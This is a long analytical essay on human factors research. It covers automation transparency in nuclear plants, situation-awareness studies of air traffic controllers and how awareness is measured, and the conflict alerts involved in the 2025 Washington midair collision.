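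They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can go wrong. Its automatic function MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Emails between the developers and the regulator show that Boeing intended it to work unnoticed. Two aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings triggered it. An invisible system is pleasant to use while it works, but a pilot who doesn't know it exists will struggle to diagnose a failure.

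Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency (the ability to see into automation) with operators in a nuclear simulator, the same kind of setting as the disputed experiment. Operators performed better when they could see what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that this could be a powerful way to compensate for the harm done by hidden automation at the equipment level.

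They advised caution about extending the principle to automation that works more like an agent, such as a program that takes on a task. The distinction is plausible because a valve controller has only a target, an output and perhaps a limit, which fit beside the valve on a diagram. The reasons for an agent's choices take up more space, and reading them is an extra task that takes the operator's time.

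The best-known theory of transparency for such agents comes from military research and specifies what an agent should reveal to support each level of situation awareness. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed its tests and found the evidence unconvincing. More transparency only sometimes improved performance as predicted, gains in awareness were small or absent, and designers had displayed the theory's levels inconsistently. The reviewers also proposed a rival vocabulary, so they have a stake in the judgement, but the inconsistencies would be a problem for any reviewer.

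The wider literature is more favourable to transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, moderately improved their speed and increased their awareness. The meta-analysis covered automation failures as well as normal operation. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which is useful only if the automation is reliable.

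Some experiments address that worry by counting responses to good and bad advice separately. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, people given more transparency accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. This is better evidence than a rise in reliance because it shows that people could distinguish correct proposals from incorrect ones.

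Accepting or rejecting a proposal is a different job from running a plant. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment with novices, notes that studies with experts in realistic settings, including Skraaning and Jamieson's, have generally found benefits too. But the experts in those studies were often supervising automation continuously, ready to intervene, rather than judging one piece of advice at a time. Researchers also cannot easily change the transparency of a realistic control room without changing something else on the screen.

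### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what researchers mean by "automation failure". In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that existing definitions are either too narrow or too broad, and use three aviation events to show what the narrow ones miss.

A narrow definition of automation failure covers only automation that stops working or produces a wrong output because it is broken. By that definition MCAS did not fail, since the software did what it was written to do. A very broad definition covers any unexpected behaviour, which makes almost every bad outcome an automation failure and makes a theory about the effects of such failures hard to test.

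Skraaning and Jamieson sort the ways automation can go wrong into groups. Elementary failures are losses of function, as when a controller loses power. Systemic failures can occur while the automation is still running. It may rely on a faulty sensor, run in conditions it was not designed for, or hide a broken component by compensating for it, as Bainbridge had warned. A third group covers faults in how the automation works with people, such as changing mode without making this clear. They treat mistakes caused by poor training, workload or company policy separately.

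They complain that experiments mostly use a few simple failures. Kanaan and Donmez, who study driving, checked this for vehicle automation. They classified 93 failure events from published experiments and put 82 in the third group, mostly hidden or unexpected mode changes. Only two experiments used a systemic failure.

The classification does not settle the original dispute. Endsley objected that nobody has shown that people respond differently to its groups, and Skraaning and Jamieson agree that this needs testing. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes a programme at Halden to test it. Operators work alone in a compact laboratory with a simulated small reactor, whose automatic systems may conflict or be used beyond their limits. Testing people one at a time makes it easier to get enough data, but it loses some realism, including the presence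 of a crew. Jamieson and Skraaning had based their case against the laboratory studies on that realism.

### AI in nuclear plants in 2026

Until recently, the automation in these arguments meant controllers and procedure software with fixed rules. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), writing from the Halden project, recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together, and reports that even regulators now embrace AI. One session at the NRC's annual conference in March 2026 included the proposal that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". Bye asks what those boundaries are, and whether each raises the same safety questions.

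The AI assistants now in use at nuclear plants work with documents and are not connected to plant controls. They gather and analyse information and leave the choice of action to people, which puts them on the safer side of the supposed boundary in the lumberjack hypothesis. They can still mislead staff by retrieving an outdated procedure or leaving out a condition when summarizing one. These errors resemble the false green checkmark, and staff need the same habit of checking the original.

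The PROMETHEUS plan is for a demonstration of an AI-driven reactor. An AI that runs a reactor would choose actions and carry them out, so its human supervisors would have the least practice at the work they might have to take over. Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to have the plant shut itself down, which reactors already do. But the reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down eight seconds into the accident, and its core was still damaged because it didn't get enough cooling afterward. Designers of an AI-driven reactor will have to decide whether people, separate automatic systems or the physics of the plant will provide that cooling if the AI fails.

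## What twenty Atlanta controllers noticed before losses of separation

Endsley, who objected to the timing of the awareness questions in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, prefers to stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the questions immediately. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) tried a version of this method on air traffic controllers who were watching replays of real losses of separation. The controllers left out a third of the aircraft and knew the speed of few of the rest, but they usually knew which pairs were too close together.

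### Fourteen errors replayed

At the time, the FAA called a loss of separation caused by a controller an "operational error". Its en route centres taped their radar data and their radio and telephone conversations, and Rodgers had helped to build SATORI, a system that played the two back together. Endsley and Rodgers chose 15 errors from 1993 and 1994 at the Atlanta centre, each within a single sector, and dropped one because of faulty tapes. Twenty fully qualified controllers left the control-room floor to watch the replays. Each saw only errors from their own part of the centre's airspace, and four controllers watched each error.

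Each replay covered the ten minutes before the error and stopped twice, two minutes before the error and at the moment it happened. At each stop the screen went blank, and the controller got a map of the sector with no aircraft on it. The controller marked every aircraft they remembered and wrote down its call sign, altitude, speed and heading, and whether it was turning, climbing or descending. They also noted which pairs had lost separation or would lose it on their present courses, and which aircraft had not finished carrying out an instruction. Finally, they rated how heavy their workload would have been if they had been handling the traffic.

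Endsley and Rodgers checked the answers against the recorded data and counted blanks as wrong.

| What the controllers reported | Correct |
|---|---|
| Aircraft on the screen | 67.1% |
| *For each aircraft they reported:* | |
| Climbing, descending or level | 66.4% |
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 59.7% |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48.4% |
| Number in the call sign | 38.4% |
| Turning left, turning right or flying straight | 35.1% |
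| Speed, within 10 knots | 28.0% |
| *For the traffic as a whole:* | |
| Pairs that had lost separation or were about to | 86.2% |
| Aircraft about to leave the sector | 63.5% |
| Aircraft still carrying out an instruction | 23.2% |

The average screen showed about 13 aircraft, and controllers reported eight of them. They had the right altitude for about five and the right speed for about two. On average they placed an aircraft 9.6 miles from its true position, nearly twice the minimum spacing. An airliner at 480 knots covers that distance in 72 seconds, and Endsley and Rodgers suggest that some of the error arose because aircraft had moved since the controller last looked.

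Most of the details that the controllers did not keep in mind were available at a glance in the data blocks. Their low score for unfinished instructions is more worrying, because they identified fewer than one in four of the aircraft that still needed watching.

### Busier screens

Controllers reported a smaller share of the aircraft as traffic increased, and the share fell steeply beyond about eight to ten aircraft. The number of aircraft alone accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in that share. For the aircraft they did report, controllers' answers on call signs, altitude, speed, heading and unfinished instructions also got worse, though the number of aircraft explained only 4 to 15 per cent of the variation in each.

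Accuracy about separation problems did not fall detectably as traffic rose (p = 0.54). Endsley and Rodgers interpret this as controllers prioritizing separation and letting go of less important details when they had too much to follow. They add that this nearly always works but occasionally causes an error when a dropped detail turns out to matter.

This is plausible, but the 86.2 per cent is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Endsley and Rodgers also list, for each error, how many of the four viewers named the two aircraft that lost separation. At the moment of the error, 47 of the 56 answers named the pair, compared with 6 of 56 two minutes earlier. If the scoring had counted that pair at both stops, the average would have been about 47 per cent. So in most cases the scorers can't have counted the coming loss at the first stop, perhaps because the original controller had not yet given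 the instruction that caused it. Controllers who saw nothing wrong at those stops presumably got full marks.

The score is therefore good evidence that controllers recognised a loss of separation once it was happening, but poor evidence that they could foresee one. It also does not count false alarms. Thirteen aircraft form 78 pairs, and a controller who listed a dozen pairs to be safe would not have been penalised for the wrong ones.

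Endsley and Rodgers also analysed 112 sets of answers as if they were independent, although they came from only 20 people. This makes the effects of traffic look more certain than they are.

### Watching instead of controlling

The Atlanta controllers were watching replays of someone else's work and had not given the instructions they later tried to recall, which probably explains part of the 23.2 per cent. The replays were also busier than usual, averaging 12.9 aircraft on the screen compared with 8.4 in a typical Atlanta sector.

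Endsley and Rodgers compare their results with those of Mogford and Tansley (1991), who froze simulations that trainee controllers were actively running.

| | Trainees, controlling | Atlanta controllers, watching |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | 82% | 48% |
| Altitude | 73% | 60% |
| Call sign | 55% | 38% (number only) |
| Speed | 53% | 28% |

The trainees remembered more in every row, despite their inexperience. Endsley and Rodgers take this as a sign that passive watching lowers awareness, the out-of-the-loop problem that researchers on reactor automation disagree about. They warn that automation could lower controllers' awareness in the same way by turning them into monitors. But the two studies differed in their traffic and possibly in how strictly they scored the answers, so we can't conclude much from the size of the gap.

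In 12 of the 14 cases, FAA investigators had recorded whether the original controller knew that the error was developing, and the controller knew in only four. For the other eight, the viewers named the right pair of aircraft in 27 of their 32 answers at the moment of the error. But the viewers also had advantages, since they had no pilots to talk to and the questions at the first stop had told them what to look for.

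Endsley and Rodgers instead emphasise that in eight of the 14 errors at least one of the four viewers missed the loss of separation, so other trained people could have made the same mistake as the original controllers. In three of those eight, a viewer had both aircraft on the map and saw no problem between them. In the other five, at least one of the aircraft was missing from the map.

Errors happened even in light traffic, once with two aircraft in the sector and once with three. Workload ratings were higher at the moment of the error than two minutes before, although the number of aircraft was no higher. A heavier workload may have helped cause the errors, or watching an error develop may have made the work feel harder.

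### What the error records add

In 1993 American en route centres recorded 430 of these errors while handling about 37 million aircraft, or one for every 86,000. FAA investigators assigned causes to each error, and Rodgers and Nye (1993) counted the causes over three and a half years. According to Endsley and Rodgers, 59 per cent of the errors involved the radar display, most often because the controller used the displayed information inappropriately. Communication problems contributed to 36 per cent. More than half of these were readback errors, in which a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly and the controller doesn't catch it. Poor coordination between controllers contributed to 15 per cent, mistakes in posting flight data to 13 per cent and poor handovers to 3 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one error can have several causes.

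Endsley and Rodgers connect this list to their own results. Controllers who remember few call-sign numbers might miss readback errors, and those who don't keep track of speed might misjudge how fast two aircraft are closing. Four of the 14 Atlanta errors came from misjudging how a situation would develop, and in another the controller expected an aircraft to descend faster than it did. But nobody checked whether the controllers with the poorest recall made the most errors.

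Jones and Endsley (1996) looked for lapses of awareness in reports that pilots and controllers had sent voluntarily to NASA. In the 33 incidents that involved controllers, 69 per cent of the problems were in perception, 19 per cent in understanding and 12 per cent in projection. In about half of the perception problems, the controller had not looked at information that was available, usually because another task had taken their attention. In nearly a fifth, the controller had known the information and forgotten it. Voluntary reports are not a fair sample, and a short written account often leaves the reason for a lapse unclear.

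*En Route Operational Errors and Situation Awareness* (Durso, Truitt and colleagues, 1998) divided the en route errors of 1993 by whether the controller had known that the error was developing. Neither the controllers' backgrounds nor the traffic distinguished the two groups. Unaware controllers were more likely to make certain technical and cognitive mistakes, and their errors were more severe. The difference in severity disappeared when the study compared controllers who had made such mistakes equally often. Lack of awareness may make errors more severe by leading to those mistakes, or the mistakes alone may explain the severity, with the label "unaware" adding nothing. Records made after the event can't settle which is right.

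A later FAA review, *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006), collected 154 documents from 1960 to 2005 and 222 attempts to reduce errors. It repeatedly found that national traffic was the best predictor of the number of errors, and that a relatively high share of errors came in a controller's first 20 minutes at a position. Several studies also found that controllers with five years' experience or less after certification were more prone to errors.

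Schroeder and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the research had produced little new information about why errors happened. Only 9 per cent of the documents described experiments, while 44 per cent described or analysed existing records. Few of the attempts to reduce errors had any follow-up, so the FAA could not tell which had worked. The records also had gaps. Since the mid-1980s, software at en route centres had automatically reported each loss of separation to a manager, but approach facilities and towers still relied on people reporting themselves or each other.

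The records also contain little about error-free work, so error counts alone can mislead. Several studies found more errors during light and moderate workload than during heavy workload. Suppose a sector is busy 10 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of its errors happen then. Most of its errors happen when it is not busy, but its hourly error rate is 2.25 times as high during busy periods. Researchers can't tell which level of workload is more dangerous without knowing how much time controllers spend at each. Schroeder and colleagues asked the FAA to collect this baseline data.

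### Memory tests and telephone calls

Asking controllers questions while the screen is blank partly tests their memory. A controller who can read an aircraft's speed from its data block has little reason to memorise it, and may only need to know where to look. On this view, the Atlanta controllers' low scores for speed and call signs could reflect sensible reliance on the display as much as poor awareness. Endsley and Rodgers reply that people who are actively running a simulation retain such details reliably.

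Endsley's freeze-and-blank method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues proposed a different test, the Situation-Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, in which the simulation keeps running and the display stays visible while the researcher measures how long the person takes to answer questions. Someone with a good grasp of the traffic should answer quickly, either from memory or by knowing where to look.

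Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, compared the two methods with 12 air traffic control instructors, who each handled five half-hour simulations of a fictitious sector. In one, a computer beeped, the traffic froze, and the instructor turned away from the radar to answer a question on a laptop. In another, the question came by telephone while the instructor kept working. Each of these two simulations had six questions, three about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict. In a third simulation, the instructors rated their own awareness and understanding. The other two contained planted errors, including a wrong readback and a pilot who did not follow an instruction.

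The instructors caught only about half of the planted errors. This fits the Atlanta controllers' trouble following up instructions, and passive watching can't be the reason here because the instructors were in full control of the traffic. Those who did well working alone did not tend to do well working with an assistant.

Durso and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted performance in the same simulation. They judged performance by an expert observer's rating and by the number of control actions remaining when the simulation ended. The table gives the percentage of the variation in performance that each measure explained, adjusted for the small number of participants. Most of the figures include a contribution from a workload rating.

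| Measure of awareness | Expert's rating | Actions left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, working alone | 69% | 29% (workload rating only) |
| Self-rating | 35% | 27% |
| Freezing (SAGAT) | 14% | 74% |
| Telephone (SPAM) | 53% | 13% |

SPAM was much better at predicting the expert's ratings, and SAGAT was much better at predicting the work left undone. The ratings and the unfinished work were almost unrelated, so it is hard to say what a good measure of awareness ought to predict. The percentages are also uncertain. With 12 people, a statistical procedure that tries several predictors and keeps the promising ones can easily find a good fit by chance, and the 74 per cent figure depends on three predictors.

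Instructors who answered more of the SAGAT questions about the future had less work left at the end, as expected, but surprisingly, those who answered more questions about the present had more. The four who were good only on the present had an average of 24 actions left, and the two who were good only on the future had eight. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers may attend to the present at the expense of the future. Six people are too few to establish that, but if it's true, combining present and future questions into one awareness score would hide an important difference, and a test made up mainly of questions about current altitudes and headings could favour the less efficient controllers.

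Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, later combined 243 studies. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well, but SAGAT was much more sensitive, detecting differences that researchers had reason to expect in 94 per cent of studies, against 64 per cent for SPAM. Endsley found no sign that SAGAT relied too heavily on memory or disturbed people's work, but SPAM was intrusive in 40 per cent of the studies checked for this problem. SPAM's telephone questions arrive while the controller is busy, so a slow answer may indicate a heavy workload instead of poor awareness.

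Endsley devised SAGAT, and the 94 per cent covers only the 64 studies that used the method as she intended. The figure for all 152 studies was 85.5 per cent, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object to another part of the analysis, the link between awareness and performance. Endsley had used statistical significance to select and score the published results, which makes effects look larger than they are. The 2026 review still recommends SAGAT as the best method available for now, but notes that the evidence for most of the 38 tools it covers is limited.

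### Whether "lost awareness" explains an error

Some critics object to the concept of situation awareness itself, however it is measured. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors researchers present everyday notions, or folk models, as science. Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency to trust automation too much, but the argument also applies to situation awareness. They say a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They add that it can't be proved wrong and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They would rather study what people do than infer uncertain states of mind.

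An error report can illustrate the first two charges. An investigator writes that a controller let two aircraft come too close because the controller had lost situation awareness, but the only evidence of that loss is that the aircraft came too close. The same explanation fits every possible error, so no error could count against it. Endsley's finding that 88 per cent of major airline accidents associated with pilot error involved a problem with awareness is open to this objection, since an analyst could probably classify most pilot errors that way afterwards.

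Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against critics who said the concepts can't be falsified. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. They had a stake in the argument because the critics had called their framework for designing automation "abracadabra".

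The Atlanta study avoids this circular reasoning because its controllers gave their answers independently of the outcome of the errors they were watching. A controller could have known every altitude and still missed the conflict, or caught it without knowing them all. The 1999 experiment also supports the defenders, since some of its measures predicted performance beyond what workload ratings could. More recently, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

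The 1999 experiment raises another problem for the concept's defenders. If awareness were one thing, good measures of it should agree, but none of the other three measures predicted how many planted errors an instructor would catch when working alone. Much of the concept's value may therefore lie in the specific questions researchers ask under its name. Saying that a controller did not notice that an aircraft was still climbing is more useful than saying that the controller lost awareness, because only the first claim can be checked against a replay and suggests what to change on the display.

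### Estimating awareness by model

Stopping the traffic to ask questions is possible only in a simulator, so researchers are trying to estimate awareness without asking. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2026), in *Predicting Situation Awareness From Physiological Signals*, hope that automated systems could use such estimates to decide when to give people more help. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) They recorded the brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating of 31 people doing simulated cockpit tasks. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions drawn from a bank of 91.

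Smith and colleagues then tested how well the signals predicted the scores in data they had not used to build the model. A result of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no better than guessing the average. The model scored 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for understanding. The signals therefore carry some information about how well a person is keeping up, but a system could not use them to detect whether the person had understood the situation. The participants were young university volunteers, and only seven had flown an aircraft.

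In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied nuclear operators instead of controllers. Experts scored 212 event reports from Chinese plants on 11 conditions, such as training, stress and interface quality, and Chen's team used the scores to model how awareness deteriorates over time. A separate neural network predicted operators' awareness from the same 11 conditions, with an average error of 13.8 per cent.

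Chen and colleagues chose reports that mentioned errors of perception or understanding, so their model had no events without such errors for comparison. In the other part of the study, the network predicts operators' ratings of their own awareness, not what they knew. In Durso's experiment, instructors who rated their own understanding more highly had more work left undone, so a network that predicts such ratings accurately could still give high scores to operators with poor awareness. Chen and colleagues also froze their simulator twice to test what the operators knew, and it would be better to train the network to predict those answers.

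## The collisions at Washington in 2025 and LaGuardia in 2026

On the night of 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2026 an airliner landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck that a controller had just cleared to cross the runway, and both pilots died. Both towers had software meant to warn controllers of a collision. The warning at Washington sounded 26 seconds before the impact, and the controller responded with a question, but the one at LaGuardia never sounded.

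### Two minutes over the Potomac

The airliner, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was a regional jet arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board. The helicopter, a Black Hawk with the call sign PAT25, carried an instructor, a crew chief and a pilot flying her annual evaluation with night vision goggles. The timeline below comes from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

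One tower controller was talking to the airplane and helicopter crews on separate frequencies, so both crews could hear the controller but not each other.

About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the jet's pilots whether they could land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. Controllers at the airport often did this to open a gap for departures from runway 1. The crew of the airplane ahead had declined, but the jet's captain agreed after some hesitation. Pilots switching to runway 33 had to turn east and then left, back across the river. Their final approach crossed a helicopter path called Route 4.

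| Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | The controller tells PAT25 about a jet just south of the Wilson Bridge, circling to runway 33. The word "circling" does not reach the helicopter. The instructor reports the jet in sight and asks for visual separation, and the controller approves. The aircraft are 6.5 nautical miles apart. |
| 26 s | The conflict alert begins. |
| 20 s | The controller asks whether PAT25 has the jet in sight. |
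| 17 s | The controller tells PAT25 to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks most of the instruction. |
| 15 s | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and asks again for visual separation. The controller approves. |
| 6 s | The instructor asks the pilot to move left, adding, "I think that's why he's asking". |
| 1 s | The jet's pilots pull up. |

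The helicopter's last recorded height was 278 feet. Its crew gave no sign of knowing that a collision was coming.

### One controller, two positions

The tower had one position for airplanes, called local control, and another for helicopters, but one controller was working both that evening. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the board's analysis of how this affected his work.

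In the last 20 minutes before the collision, the controller was responsible for between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, when he had five airplanes and five helicopters. The pressure eased when a helicopter left, so he did not ask for help, though he would have if two more helicopters had called. About 90 seconds before the collision he had seven airplanes and five helicopters, two more aircraft than at the earlier peak but still short of the point at which he would have asked for help. He and the pilots made 29 transmissions in the last two minutes, about one every four seconds. In the Atlanta study, the share of aircraft that en route controllers could recall fell steeply beyond eight to ten.

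The tower had enough staff to split the two positions, and the decision was the supervisor's. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the NTSB investigator Brian Soper (2026) traced how the tower's rule became less strict. Under the 2016 wording, the helicopter position "must be open" during set hours. By 2023 the wording was that it "must normally" be separate, and by 2024 that it "should normally" be. On the day of the accident, the position was separate for less than an hour and a half.

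The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, including more than two in the supervisor's position, and no rule required supervisors to take breaks. He told investigators that the positions did not need to be split because the controller had only one helicopter at a time. The radio record shows as many as five. Because his belief can be checked against a recording, investigators need not infer a loss of situation awareness from the accident itself, as critics of the concept complain they do.

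The controller's assistant was also supposed to watch for conflicts. She was writing down what the helicopters were doing when she heard the alert.

It is less certain that a second controller would have prevented the collision. Some of the tower's controllers preferred to combine the positions because they then did not have to coordinate with a colleague. The NTSB concluded only that if the positions had been separate, PAT25 "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory".

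### Leaving separation to the pilots

Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for staying clear of it. The FAA sets no minimum distance for this, so the usual three miles no longer applies. At Washington, visual separation was the main way of keeping helicopters and airplanes apart whenever the weather allowed. It reduced the controllers' work, so they had a reason to approve it early.

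Helicopter crews also learned to request visual separation early. One pilot admitted to investigators that he sometimes answered a traffic advisory before he had found the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. The instructor in PAT25 answered so quickly that the NTSB thinks he probably had the same habit. The jet was then 6.5 miles away, one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. The controller could not tell whether the instructor had seen the right airplane or only expected to see it, because pilots give the same reply in both cases.

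Controllers had also grown casual about the procedure. In November 2024, FAA reviewers heard some controllers tell arriving pilots that a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter's crew had said so.

Even careful pilots often see other aircraft late. Night-vision goggles narrow the field of view, and aircraft lights are hard to pick out against a lit city. In test flights, pilots without an alert mostly spotted a conflicting aircraft only when it was within one or two nautical miles. In a model based on those flights, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft does not reach 85 per cent until 12 seconds before the collision, assuming daylight and a closing speed of 120 knots. PAT25 and the jet were closing at about 200 knots.

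### Why a slowly closing conflict is hard to see

Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at steady speeds and will collide in T seconds. If r is the position of one relative to the other now, then t seconds later its relative position is

r(1 − t/T).

As two aircraft on a collision course get closer, each stays in the same direction from the other. The other aircraft therefore appears still from either cockpit, making it harder to notice in peripheral vision, which is much better at detecting movement than detail.

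The only other sign is that the aircraft looks bigger as it approaches, and most of this growth comes just before a collision. An aircraft of width w, closing at speed s, looks about w/(sτ) radians wide when it is τ seconds away. A jet with a 76-foot wingspan closing at 200 knots, or 338 feet a second, looks about 0.6 degrees wide at 20 seconds, a little wider than the full moon. It looks 1.3 degrees wide at 10 seconds, 2.6 at 5 seconds, and nearly 13 at 1 second. At night a pilot may see only its lights.

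The geometry at Washington was less simple because the jet kept turning until six seconds before the collision. Its direction from the helicopter therefore changed for most of the last minute. The turn made the controller's task harder, though. Extending the two tracks in straight lines would not have shown where they would meet, so he had to picture the rest of the jet's turn.

He also had good reason to expect nothing unusual, because helicopters regularly flew close to landing airplanes there and this crew had said it could see the jet. An ordinary crossing looks much like the start of a collision until late. In the minute and a half before the alert, the gap shrank from 6.5 nautical miles to less than two, while the controller was talking to aircraft mostly south and west of the airport. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds, on average,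 to detect various abnormal events, so an automatic alert 26 seconds before a collision was valuable.

### The conflict alert and the missing safety alert

The tower's conflict alert combined a sound, a flashing "CA" beside each aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list. Software triggered it using three sets of rules, one for aircraft whose straight paths would bring them too close, one that allowed for manoeuvres, and one based on how close the aircraft already were. The alert was the same whichever set applied, so the controller had to work out how serious the conflict was.

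Alerts could be heard behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Radar data for the last 18 minutes show five separate alerts. Controllers said they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the problem.

The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when the alert for PAT25 began. He called PAT25 six seconds later. He remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan, although the alert was already sounding when he spoke.

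FAA rules called for a safety alert at this point. The controller should have called both crews, said "traffic alert", given each the position of the other aircraft and, if possible, told them to turn, climb or descend, ending with "immediately". Instead he asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight. The question did not help them find it, and the instructor could answer yes while looking at another airplane. The controller also told them to "pass behind that CRJ", but most of the instruction was lost, and it did not say where the jet was. He gave the jet's pilots no advisory or safety alert about the helicopter. They could hear his question to PAT25, and their collision-avoidance system called out "Traffic, traffic" at about the same time, but neither gave the helicopter's position.

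Homendy's explanation is that the controller lacked time and attention. Asking a question takes less thought than working out a position, a distance and an escape manoeuvre, and he had dozens of other things to track.

The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert could have let either crew avoid the collision. That seems right, but the margin was small. If the controller had begun the alert 20 seconds before impact and taken five seconds to say it, and the pilot had taken five seconds to react, about ten seconds would have remained. A helicopter descending at 500 feet a minute loses some 80 feet in that time, which might have been enough for a near miss.

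### Do false alerts make controllers ignore real ones?

The NTSB also suspects that so many unnecessary alerts dulled controllers' responses. In 2006, after a study of 11 accidents, it had already expressed "serious concern" about the effectiveness of controllers' alerts, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2006), a trade news item. However, accident files are a poor test of effectiveness because they leave out the alerts that controllers handled well.

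The board's main evidence is a study the FAA ordered after several incidents of this kind. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched radar data to voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at 5 en route centres and 17 approach and tower facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the en route alerts and 44 per cent of the others. In 67 per cent of the cases where they did respond, they had acted before the alert. The study estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning that the software had followed its rules correctly but the alert was not useful to the controller.

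That estimate seems to come from multiplying the other figures. Controllers in en route centres responded to 38 per cent of alerts, and about a third of those responses came after the alert. The remaining 87 per cent of alerts either drew no response or came after the controller had already responded. The same calculation for the other facilities gives about 81 per cent. This method would also count an important alert that a controller ignored as a nuisance. No such alert seems to have led to an operational error, since none was recorded in the wider sample of 1,573 conflict alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues wrote that high nuisance rates "may" desensitise controllers, but did not test this.

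Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested whether false alerts teach controllers to ignore real ones. They analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts at en route centres and judged 45 per cent of the alerts false, with the rate varying from 28 to 58 per cent between centres. If false alerts had this effect, the centres with the most false alerts should have had more missed or delayed responses to true alerts. Those centres had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses were slower. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came on.

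This is good evidence against a strong "cry wolf" effect in en route work, but it can't rule out a rare one. If controllers disregarded one true alert in a thousand, a sample of this size, about 270 true alerts, would contain no examples about three times in four. A busy system produces enough alerts for such a rate to matter. The finding also may not apply to towers, where controllers look out of the window and aircraft are much closer together.

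False alerts can also be far more common than in the American figures. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system covering upper airspace in West Africa and judged 313 of them false.

Wickens and colleagues found that when two aircraft's paths were hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to tell them about a conflict but were less likely to act when it did. The Washington collision, in which a jet turned towards a helicopter at night, may well be such a case, though the cases in the study came from en route radar.

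### An alert that does not show how bad things are

An alert that sounds the same for every conflict gives controllers little reason to act at once, even if they never grow tired of it. Suppose a tower gets 100 alerts in a week and two of them need immediate action. A controller who hears one has a 2 per cent chance of facing an emergency. If the software gave a separate, louder alert to ten of the conflicts, including both emergencies, the chance after a louder alert would be 20 per cent, and the controller would have much more reason to drop everything else.

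Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert's rules, but their findings do not refute this argument for graded alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended grading in 2007. The problem resembles the one at Milford Haven, where designers had marked 87 per cent of the alarms as high priority.

Grading alerts by severity works only if the software can judge the danger. An FAA manager testified that available improvements could give each of the three sets of rules its own colour or sound. But these colours would not be a reliable guide to severity, because a rule based on closeness can be triggered by two aircraft already moving apart, while a rule that projects straight paths may detect a real collision course. At Washington, if helicopters often flew close to landing jets, the loudest alert would also have sounded on ordinary evenings.

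### What the NTSB blamed

In the probable cause published with *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB listed the helicopter route first. It blamed the FAA for placing the route close to a runway's approach path, failing to review it regularly and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation.

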